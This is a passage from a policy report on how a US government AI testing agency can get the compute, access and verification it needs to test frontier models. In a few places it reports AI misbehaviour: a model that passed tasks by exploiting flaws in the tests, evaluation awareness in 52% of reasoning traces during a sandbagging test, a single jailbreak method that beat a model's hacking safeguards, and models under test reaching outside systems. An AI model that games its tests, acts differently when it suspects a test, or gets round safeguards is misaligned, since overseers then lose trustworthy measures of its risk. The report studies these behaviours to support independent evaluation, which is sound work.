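The agreement also has to settle who controls the test environment. In 2026, models under test reached real outside systems from environments that developers and independent testers, including UK AISI, had set up. OpenAI (2026) said in response that it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. Stricter rules could prevent accidents, but they could also stop the agency from testing a model under the conditions a real attacker would have.

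### Logs and the report

Both the agency and the developer can keep a log. The agency's scaffold records every prompt, answer and command. At four bytes per token, the 5.7 billion tokens of new text in the worked case would fill about 23 gigabytes, so the agency can easily keep its own copy. It still needs the developer to provide the model's full chain of thought and a record of when the filters were triggered.

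Reviewing detailed records of a test can change its result. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take humans. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

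Reading the chain of thought can also make a good result less reassuring. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control samples. Apollo could not have known this from the answers alone. OpenAI has given Apollo and METR access to reasoning traces since GPT-5.

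The developer's log may contain the agency's secret questions as well. OpenAI has offered outside testers zero data retention (a promise not to store their prompts and answers) "where needed", which suggests that testers have to ask for it. Sometimes the developer already knows the questions, as when OpenAI supplied the malicious requests that UK AISI used to test GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. AISI still found a single method that got past the safeguards on all of them, so a test can produce an unwelcome result even when the developer has chosen some of its contents.

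Under the contract extracts, a private tester needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing its report, and anything an unreleased model produces is OpenAI's confidential material. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy. METR, Apollo and Irregular have all published reports after such a review.

These terms are most restrictive for models that a company uses only internally. A model counts as unreleased if the public cannot use it on the planned publication date, so OpenAI could block a report on an internal model for as long as it did not release the model. In one extract, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

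A federal agency would presumably negotiate different terms, and it can warn officials without publishing anything. The administration has stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments, so the developer's approval is not the main obstacle at present.

### When politics decides who gets access

The clearest documented case of a government tester losing access is from September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from UK AISI. The request involved politics rather than a dispute over a test. The administration wanted to make sure the models were secure before partners received them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business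 Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

It is less certain that the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says it did, but Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given no explanation.

Butcher, summarising the Telegraph, credits the October reversal to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the reversal restored access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

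UK AISI might not have been able to buy access after release. Business Standard reported that earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

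The September request benefited CAISI by putting American testers first. But an administration that can tell developers which testers to exclude could also tell them to work with the NSA instead of CAISI. A compute plan for testing closed models should therefore include other useful work for the agency's staff and machines, such as testing open-weight models, in case a developer or the White House withdraws access.

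### Ways to check what the developer did

An agency can reduce most of these risks, but some remedies are only promises, while others give evidence the agency can check itself.

| Remedy | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No retention of prompts | The developer has promised not to store the questions | Whether it kept the promise |
| Private test sets | The model probably had not seen the questions before their first use | Whether the developer trains on them afterwards |
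| Signed identification of the model | Which version the developer says it ran | Whether it really ran that version |
| Repeat tests after release | Whether the public version performs like the tested one | Abilities that the released safeguards block |
| Confidential computing | Which software and weights the chips ran | Flaws in the chips or in the software |

An agency can partly check a developer's promise not to retain test questions by putting invented names in them. If a later model can complete a sentence containing one of these names, the developer has probably trained on the question. If the model cannot, the agency has learned little, because the developer could have removed the names before training.

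The agency can also hold back part of a private test set. Suppose it writes 400 tasks of similar difficulty and uses only 200 of them on this year's model. Next year, it runs all 400 on the developer's new model. A much higher score on the reused tasks would suggest that the developer had trained on them. With one attempt per task and scores near 50%, the difference has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the gap would have to be about 10 points to be convincing. The second test would expose the other 200 tasks too, so the agency would need to write more for the following year.

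The developer can identify a model by putting its weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string. The server attaches the string to every answer, along with a digital signature that only the developer's key can produce. In an ordinary system, a dishonest developer could still attach the right string to another model's answers. The signature would then be useful mainly as evidence in a later dispute. The signed record should also list the system prompt, filters and reasoning settings, since they can change the answers without changing the weights.

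Repeat tests are cheap by comparison. Once a model is on sale, the agency can open an ordinary customer account without using its own name and run 200 short tasks for about $1,700 at the prices in the worked case. It should choose harmless tasks that it also ran before release, such as repairing software, because the public version's filters might block an attack on a practice network. A large difference in scores would show that the two versions were not equivalent, or that the developer had changed the settings. The agency would learn this too late to affect the release, but it could demand an explanation before testing the company's next model.

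Confidential computing would give the strongest evidence. The developer loads the model into a secure enclave on its own servers. The chip records which software and weights it has loaded, and signs the record with a key that its manufacturer built in. The agency checks the signature, then encrypts its questions so that only the enclave can read them. This hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the agency, but both have to trust the chip's design.

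*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) examines this method as a way for states to check each other's AI systems. It finds that the method still has unsolved technical problems, and that states could probably get around it until research makes substantial progress. A company under contract with its own government has more to lose from cheating than a rival state does, so a weaker version of it might be good enough for CAISI.

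Another proposal is to repeat part of the work on separate chips that both sides guard. If the developer had secretly used a weaker model for 10% of the 2,500 attempts in the worked case, and the agency repeated 25 attempts chosen at random, the agency would have a 93% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. This might need only one or two servers, though the developer would have to put a copy of the weights on them. The two sets of chips would also have to give matching answers, which is difficult because tiny rounding differences can lead a model to choose a different word.

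In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If the methods work on frontier models, CAISI could use its most sensitive biological questions on a developer's servers without revealing them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

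Testing a finished model over a network also misses what happens before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before the public gets it. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and an outsider cannot check these by sending questions to the model.

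In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic started with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The highest tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it so far.

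OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have described their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
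|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, and selected evaluations |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal models |
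| Right to explain limits | METR can dispute redactions publicly | Apollo can describe its conditions and how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined |

Only Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to the September pledges. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's programme and its choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

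Much of the criticism concerns contact with OpenAI's staff. Apollo can speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, although it can suggest names (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). It can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships (NPR report in Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

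Some evaluators also have business ties to the companies. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. But it funds the work of Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

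Despite these limits, embedded teams can do work that an agency could not do on its own cluster. At OpenAI, METR plans to examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. It will be able to query checkpoints from the run, read records of the model's attempts and set its own priorities within the agreed access. To recreate that run, an agency would need the developer's data and code and an enormous number of chips. Even with the finished weights, it would not have the records METR wants to read.

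None of this gives CAISSI any new access, because the evaluators are private organisations. CAISSI could ask for similar terms for its own staff. It will know more about how well the terms work when the reports come out, probably in 2027 for OpenAI's pilots.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Other regulators work on site at the companies they inspect and don't need equivalent facilities of their own. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency work inside the largest US banks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants, usually at least two per site.

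Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners can do this because the law gives them power over the companies that host them. Nuclear plants must give inspectors free office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Bank examiners can question a bank's officers under oath. Their agencies can both impose penalties, and the nuclear commission can order a plant to shut down. Companies pay for much of this supervision through compulsory fees, and they cannot withhold the fees over a finding they dislike.

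A similar law for AI could require developers to give CAISSI desks, logs, a fixed amount of computing time and whichever version of a model it asked for. It could also ban training on the agency's questions. For closed models, such a law would solve more problems than a government cluster, because owning chips does not give an agency the right to put a developer's weights on them. If the law guaranteed access to the developer's servers, CAISSI would have much less reason to own hardware for testing closed models.

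Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of resident bank examiners, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR's researchers have desks and laptops, as the examiners do, but they lack the examiners' legal powers. Anthropic chose METR, set the terms and could presumably end the arrangement. CAISI's position is not much stronger, since its agreements are voluntary and Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing.

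Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, whereas large banks get whole teams of examiners (in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Six people will have to leave a lot unread. But nuclear plants also have few resident inspectors, and when those inspectors find a problem, they can call on specialists and on the commission's legal powers, which METR would lack even with a larger team.

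The administration may be moving slightly towards mandatory rules for developers. Its AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). That is a much weaker requirement than having to admit inspectors.

Even if the agency had legal powers, a developer that saw its tests could train its next model to pass them, whereas a bank's accounts stay the same even if the bank knows what an examiner will ask. Enforcing a law against such training would still require technical checks. The agency would also need people who know how to run large experiments. When OpenAI studied the worst that someone could do by fine-tuning gpt-oss, it asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work, because few organisations outside the major developers had the infrastructure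 and expertise. The reviewers' advice led OpenAI to change its final training process. But an agency that only reviewed a developer's experiments could miss a danger that the developer had not thought to test for.

Without legal powers, CAISSI can try to get some of the same protection by contract. It could ask each developer for a minimum speed, signed records of the model version, full reasoning traces and 90 days' notice before ending access. If a developer refused any of these terms, CAISSI could tell the officials who rely on its findings which ones.

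## Donated compute and cloud credits

An agency that tests closed models on their developers' servers still has to decide who pays for the tokens. At list prices, running two configurations on 20 models costs about $4.1 million a year, or two-fifths of the annual budget that AP reported for CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026). Free use would remove much of that cost, and companies usually offer it as credits rather than money.

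### What a credit buys

A credit is prepaid use of one supplier's service. The supplier meters the agency's use and subtracts its price from the balance before sending a bill. At $16 per chip-hour, a $1 million credit would run 32 chips for almost 12 weeks. It would run 120 chips, the number required for full fine-tuning of Mistral Large 4, for about 22 days.

The agency can spend donated credits only with the company that issued them, so Amazon credits don't buy time on Google's chips and OpenAI credits don't buy answers from Claude. Credits also usually expire, which is a problem because testing comes in bursts. Suppose a $1 million credit lasts for one calendar year, routine work uses $60,000 a month, and each three-week test of a large open-weight model uses $258,000. If no such model appears, $280,000 expires unused in December. If two appear by March, the credit runs out around the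 end of August.

A supplier of cloud credits may exclude its newest chips, or other companies' models that it resells. Even a credit with no exclusions doesn't guarantee that chips will be available, and it doesn't raise the limit on tokens per minute. An agency should get the exclusions, expiry date and guaranteed capacity in writing before it includes a credit in its compute plan.

A credit's face value can also overstate what it saves the agency. If the agency could have negotiated a 30% discount as a paying customer, a $1 million credit replaces only $700,000 of spending. The supplier's cost may be lower still, especially if the chips would otherwise have been idle.

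### Who gives the credits

Credits from the developer under test are the hardest to reconcile with independence. The developer can affect the result without interfering with the test, by giving too few credits. In the worked case, a long hacking attempt costs $172, so a $10,000 credit covers 58 attempts, or about one for each of the 50 long tasks instead of the planned ten. The agency would probably miss successes that a patient attacker would find, and its report would make the model look safer than it is.

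A cloud company's credits leave the agency more control, but Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. These companies gain when those developers do well and might also welcome a harsh report on a rival such as DeepSeek.

Chip makers sell to nearly all the developers, so they have less reason to care which model performs best in tests, but they have a reason to dislike any finding that slows the whole industry's purchases. Nvidia has also invested in several developers and publishes its own models, while AMD agreed in 2025 to let OpenAI acquire up to about a tenth of AMD's shares. A chip maker's gift can also tie a tester to its products, since software tuned for one company's chips takes work to move to another's.

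Google belongs in all three groups. It develops Gemini, rents out computers and designs its own AI chips.

### The Genesis Mission pledges

The largest current donation of this kind to the US government is to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. By July 2026 the mission had grown to more than 15 agencies and over $5 billion in federal commitments, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). On 8 October, eleven companies pledged another $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing resources. The amounts below come from MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*.

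| Company | Pledge | Reported period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion | Five years |
| AMD | $500 million | – |
| OpenAI | $200 million | – |
| Anthropic | $150 million | Three years |
| Google | $150 million | – |
| AMP, Emerald AI | $100 million each | – |
| Amazon Web Services | $50 million | Up to three years |
| Armada, Crusoe, Micron | $50 million each | – |

CAISSI has agreements to test models from three of these companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Together they pledged $500 million. Anthropic's share alone is $50 million a year, about five times CAISSI's reported budget.

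The companies pledged credits and tools, not cash. The Vanguard USA notes that the White House fact sheet omits the delivery period, how the contributions will be divided among agencies and how their dollar values were calculated. Some companies have disclosed part of this information. *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nvidia's pledge runs for five years but that the company has not itemised it. Anthropic is offering researchers its Claude products and API credits, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI*. Amazon will choose among research proposals and apply its credits to contracts that agencies already have.

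It is also unclear how the companies will reserve capacity for scientists while paying customers compete for the same chips, a problem that The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* raises. The October total may overlap with earlier promises. In July, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in partner support, some of it direct funding.

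None of the eleven pledges is publicly earmarked for testing models. GovCIO Media reports that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has joined the mission, so CAISI might be able to propose a project. It would have to present the work as science, and a routine check of a new model before release may not qualify.

A separate offer that followed the summit does concern testing, though the only account of it comes from a Russian technology site, iXBT. *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026) describes Grid Defense, a service from a computing platform called National Compute. An AI agent would run the tests, and each government department would get its own confidential criteria so that developers could not train their models on the answers. Users with government, military or university addresses would each receive $100 in credits. At the worked case's prices, $100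 is enough for 11 short hacking attempts but not for a single long one.

### How METR handles free tokens

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. It also takes no payment for its risk assessments.

Donations pay for METR's work. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, around seven times CAISSI's annual budget. UK AISI is one of METR's funders.

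METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In an earlier appeal for funds, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as none came from senior decision-makers and the total stayed below half its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier AI companies, including gifts made at their direction.

METR still receives free tokens, which Barnes listed as an example of its conflicting incentives. Barnes also noted that several companies gave METR access for research even when it was not evaluating their models. This continuing access probably creates more dependence than tokens for a single test. Losing the tokens for one evaluation costs a tester one report, but if a company cuts off all free use, the tester may have to rebuild its daily work around other models.

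METR promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove in the assessment it affects. That helps readers, but "significant" could mean anything from a negligible share to most of an organisation's computing. In each report, a tester could give the list-price value of its free tokens alongside its total compute costs, so readers could see how much of the work depends on the company's help. Publishing these figures may require the company's consent, and METR's confidentiality policy sorts information about funding and company relationships into six levels, from public to tightly restricted (METR (2026)).

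### The dispute over FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath is the best-documented case of a developer's support damaging trust in a test, although OpenAI gave Epoch AI money for the benchmark rather than credits. Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems that models could not have seen in training. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored below 2%. The same day, Epoch posted a new version of its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, which Epoch had not mentioned in earlier versions.

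In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that mathematicians had written problems without knowing about OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He said the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

Epoch then published more of the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the questions and solutions, except for a 50-problem set that Epoch was still finishing. OpenAI would get only the questions for that set. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was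 paying, though it acknowledged that the contract would have let it tell all of them.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several commenters answered that a company could still benefit by using the scores to choose between experimental models. This can inflate a result even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 250 such problems, and each version's true success rate is 25%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average.

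None of these accounts shows that OpenAI misused the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*).

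Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. The benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, now states that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more and most paid work, including two more FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026. It lists a $600,000 grant for compute from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, so at least some of Epoch's money for running models doesn't come from the models' developers.

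The 50 problems with hidden solutions are a more limited safeguard. A score near 25% on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 points, so a tester could use them to detect a greatly inflated score but not the 5-point advantage in the example. A government tester that accepts a developer's help should keep ownership of every question and refuse any term that lets the developer decide when the public learns about the arrangement.

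### What federal law allows

METR and Epoch can accept any gift their own policies permit, but a federal agency needs a law that lets it accept one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, explains in its *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* that an agency cannot add to its appropriation from outside sources without statutory authority. Without this rule, a company could restore a programme that Congress had decided to cut.

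Section 1522 of title 15 of the US Code lets the Secretary of Commerce accept gifts of property to help the Commerce Department's work, and requires the department to follow the donor's terms as nearly as possible. A donated server is plainly property, but a cloud credit is closer to a promise of services, so CAISI would need the department's lawyers to decide whether the section covers credits. The lawyers should also treat the donor's terms as binding.

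The Antideficiency Act prohibits agencies from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies, because the provider might later ask Congress for payment. GAO does not count a service as voluntary if the provider agrees in writing, in advance, that it will not be paid. A developer that offers free tokens should sign such an agreement before the test begins.

A cooperative research and development agreement may be a better option. Under section 3710a of title 15, a company can contribute money, staff, services or equipment to a joint project with a federal laboratory, and the laboratory can contribute anything except money. The order that created the Genesis Mission lists these agreements as one way for partners to take part, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They suit work such as developing a new test method, but are less suitable for judging a company's model because the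 company becomes the agency's research partner and helps define the project.

The Antideficiency Act also forbids officials to commit more money than Congress has provided, and credits can make it easy to do so by accident. If a credit runs out on a Friday evening while 120 chips are running at $16 an hour each, the agency could owe about $115,000 after 60 hours. If it has not set aside funds for that bill, it may have broken the law. An official who knowingly and wilfully breaks it risks up to two years in prison. The agency should insist that the supplier stop the service when the credit runs out, because an email alert about a low balance isn't enough. It should also save its work often, or it could lose a long training run when the service stops.

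Standard customer terms can cause the same kind of violation. Some require the customer to cover the supplier's legal losses without limit, and the Justice Department concluded in 2012 that an official who accepts such a clause violates the Act. Federal contracting rules now make these clauses unenforceable against the government in ordinary purchases, but an engineer who clicks "accept" on a free trial may bypass the contracting office.

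### The proposed NIST Foundation

The EPIC Act would create a new route for private support by setting up a nonprofit NIST Foundation. IFP, a Washington think tank, says companies and philanthropies could use the foundation to support parts of NIST, including CAISSI. IFP expects the foundation to be most useful for fellowships and large industry partnerships, and says CAISSI would still need appropriations for its core work. Members of Congress have introduced the bill in two successive Congresses, and will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current one ends in early January 2027.

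If a foundation collected money from many donors and bought compute with it, CAISSI could choose the supplier, and no donor could cut off a particular test. But OpenAI's credits would leave CAISSI just as dependent on OpenAI even if they came through a foundation.

Industry money can also influence a project after passing through a foundation. In 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended a $100 million trial of moderate drinking after an internal review found that staff had solicited the alcohol industry's support and discussed the planned study with it. Alcohol companies had agreed to pay much of the trial's cost through NIH's foundation. A NIST Foundation would need rules that keep CAISI's testers out of fundraising and donors out of test design.

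IFP's budget suggests that CAISSI does not need donations to pay for basic compute. IFP estimates that a fully equipped centre would cost $84 million a year, with compute at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP says roughly 70% of it is flexible. The agency's leaders could find $5.7 million there if they thought the testing important enough, though this would leave less for other NIST laboratories.

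### The fees drug companies pay

Drug companies help pay for the reviews of their own products through standard fees rather than contributions negotiated each time. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, they have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee with each application, and they also pay annual fees for approved products. In fiscal year 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. The law allows some exemptions, such as for a small company's first application, but a company cannot offer more for a lenient reviewer or demand a refund after a rejection.

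The law also lets the FDA collect the fees only if Congress appropriates a minimum amount for the agency, so lawmakers cannot shift the whole cost to industry. But fees now fund roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, and the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry before Congress renews the law every five years. Drug companies together therefore have considerable influence over how the system works, even though they have no say over the fee for an individual review.

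The fees paid for more reviewers, and reviews became faster. GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose slightly, from about 3.1% in the eight years before the fees to about 3.5% in the eight years after. That difference is weak evidence of harm because so few drugs were withdrawn.

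*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data behind this result. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to safety problems. On these figures, the benefits seem to have outweighed the harm, but the deadlines deserve more suspicion than the payments.

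A fee for testing AI models could be much smaller than the drug fee. The thorough plan with 15 configurations costs about $1.55 million per model, a third as much, and the modest plan costs about $207,000. Congress would have to pass a law letting CAISI collect and keep the fee, since agencies normally have to send their receipts to the Treasury. Congress would also have to make testing compulsory, because if developers could avoid the fee by declining the test, it would discourage the cooperation that CAISI now relies on.

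The law should not copy the FDA's deadlines without adjustment, because a tester that had to finish 90% of its work in 30 days could meet the goal by making fewer attempts at each task. Requiring a minimum number of attempts and tokens for the most dangerous tasks would make that harder.

### Making donated compute safer to use

Without a fee law, paying list price is the cleanest way to deal with a developer, although the developer still controls the servers. At list price, the agency can buy as many attempts as the test needs. An unreleased model has no list price, but the agency and developer could use the price of the developer's most expensive released model and settle the difference after release.

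Credits are harder to pool than money. If five developers each paid $1 million into a fund, the agency could spend the $5 million on testing wherever it liked, but five $1 million credits would remain separate balances, each usable only with its issuer. Using OpenAI's credits to grade Claude's transcripts might avoid conflicts of interest, but it would send Anthropic's confidential outputs to a competitor.

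Using several suppliers protects the agency against losing one of them. If each of four cloud companies provides a quarter of the chips for open-weight models, one company's withdrawal delays the work but does not stop it. However, engineers have to keep the software running on all four services, which may not be worth the effort for a team that needs only 32 chips. Having several suppliers helps less with closed models. An agency can sometimes reach the same model through more than one cloud company, but the developer decides which companies may offer it.

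Fixed terms are easier to obtain and cost the agency nothing. A donor could commit the full amount for at least two years, give up any right to end the credit because of what the agency finds, and agree to inspect what the agency runs only as far as billing and security require. If a company won't give up the right to end the credit over a finding, the agency should leave that credit out of its plan.

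An agency should disclose donated compute before it tests a model, as the FrontierMath dispute showed. CAISSI cannot currently publish its assessments of models, but it could publish a register of every donation, listing the donor, the value at list price, the expiry date and the conditions. Officials who receive a confidential report on a model would need the same information about any donations used in that test.

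The agency could then accept credits for work it could do without, such as trying out new scaffolds, training its own graders on open-weight models and checking for software faults. It would use appropriated money for the final scored runs. At the worked case's prices, those runs would cost the full $4.1 million for 20 models in two configurations, which is too much for an agency that also has to pay salaries from a $10 million budget. It could instead run one configuration for about $2.1 million and add the second for models that come close to a dangerous threshold.

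## Government supercomputers and the NAIRR pilot

A tester that cannot afford chips and would rather not accept them from companies can apply for time on supercomputers the government already owns. Testing one large open-weight model takes about 16,000 chip-hours (32 chips for three weeks), which the biggest US government supercomputers can supply in under an hour. The harder problems for CAISI are getting time when a new model appears and running its software on machines built for other work.

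### How the NAIRR pilot works

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) started in January 2024 as a two-year pilot that gives US researchers compute, data, models and training. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, leads it with 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

The public part of the NAIRR pilot consists mostly of university supercomputers that NSF had already paid for. Companies add cloud time, software and free use of their models. NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company, had promised one million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) also lists OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers of models. In January 2026, the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were paused.

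Federal agencies may apply to the NAIRR pilot. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists them as eligible, along with universities, nonprofits, federally funded research centres and some small companies. Individual machines can have narrower eligibility rules.

Applicants request machine time in a proposal of up to three pages, which must show how they calculated the amount. At least two reviewers read each proposal in a monthly round, and a committee then matches the successful projects to machines, sometimes with less time than they asked for. Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to expect a decision within three months, then one to three weeks of setup. In its older call, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility promised a decision by the end of the month. Projects have to use their time within 12 months.

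Reviewers answer requests for start-up projects faster, within two weeks, but the award covers only one machine for up to three months. CAISI could use a start-up project to check that its software runs and to estimate how many chip-hours to ask for in a larger request.

### How much compute the pilot had in 2024

The best-known estimate of the pilot's capacity comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its analysts converted the rated speed of the hardware at the six initial sites to a common number format (two bytes per number) and added up the results. The total was 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion operations a second, which they equated to about 5,000 H100s.

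That conversion implies about 754 trillion operations a second per chip, which matches the slower version of the H100. The version in most large AI servers is rated at about 990 trillion, so the same total would equal only 3,800 of those. The estimate assumes that every chip runs at full speed, and it ignores memory.

Most of this capacity was not available to AI projects all year, because the machines also ran climate models, physics simulations and other work. CSET therefore also counted the time allocated to AI projects, about 3.3 million chip-hours or node-hours (a node is one server in a supercomputer). It left out 750,000 hours not assigned to a particular machine, and the rest came to 3.2 yottaFLOPs, or 3.2 trillion trillion operations.

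Together, the machines could do that many operations in less than ten days. The allocation was equivalent to about 1.2 million H100 chip-hours, not much more than Voltage Park alone later promised.

CSET did not publish an average share per project. If 100 projects had divided the time equally, each would have had about 11,800 H100-hours, or 32 chips for 15 days. That is most of the compute needed for one full test of a large open-weight model. Real shares were probably very uneven, because Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer supplied 87.5% of the total capacity and the lab wanted projects that needed at least a fifth of the machine.

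Summit was also due to close in October 2024. The other initial machines were together roughly as fast as 625 H100s, so the figure of 5,000 is a poor guide to what NAIRR has offered since.

### NAIRR in late 2026

By April 2024, Congress had not appropriated any money specifically for NAIRR (Antypas, *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot*, 2024). The fiscal 2026 spending package, which became law on 23 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), gave NAIRR $30 million, according to a University of Colorado summary. The package also allowed up to $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement (MacKenzie, *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*).

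If NSF spent the whole $30 million on reserved chips at $6 an hour each, it could rent about 570 for a year, to be shared among all the country's researchers. The federal task force that designed NAIRR had proposed $2.6 billion over six years.

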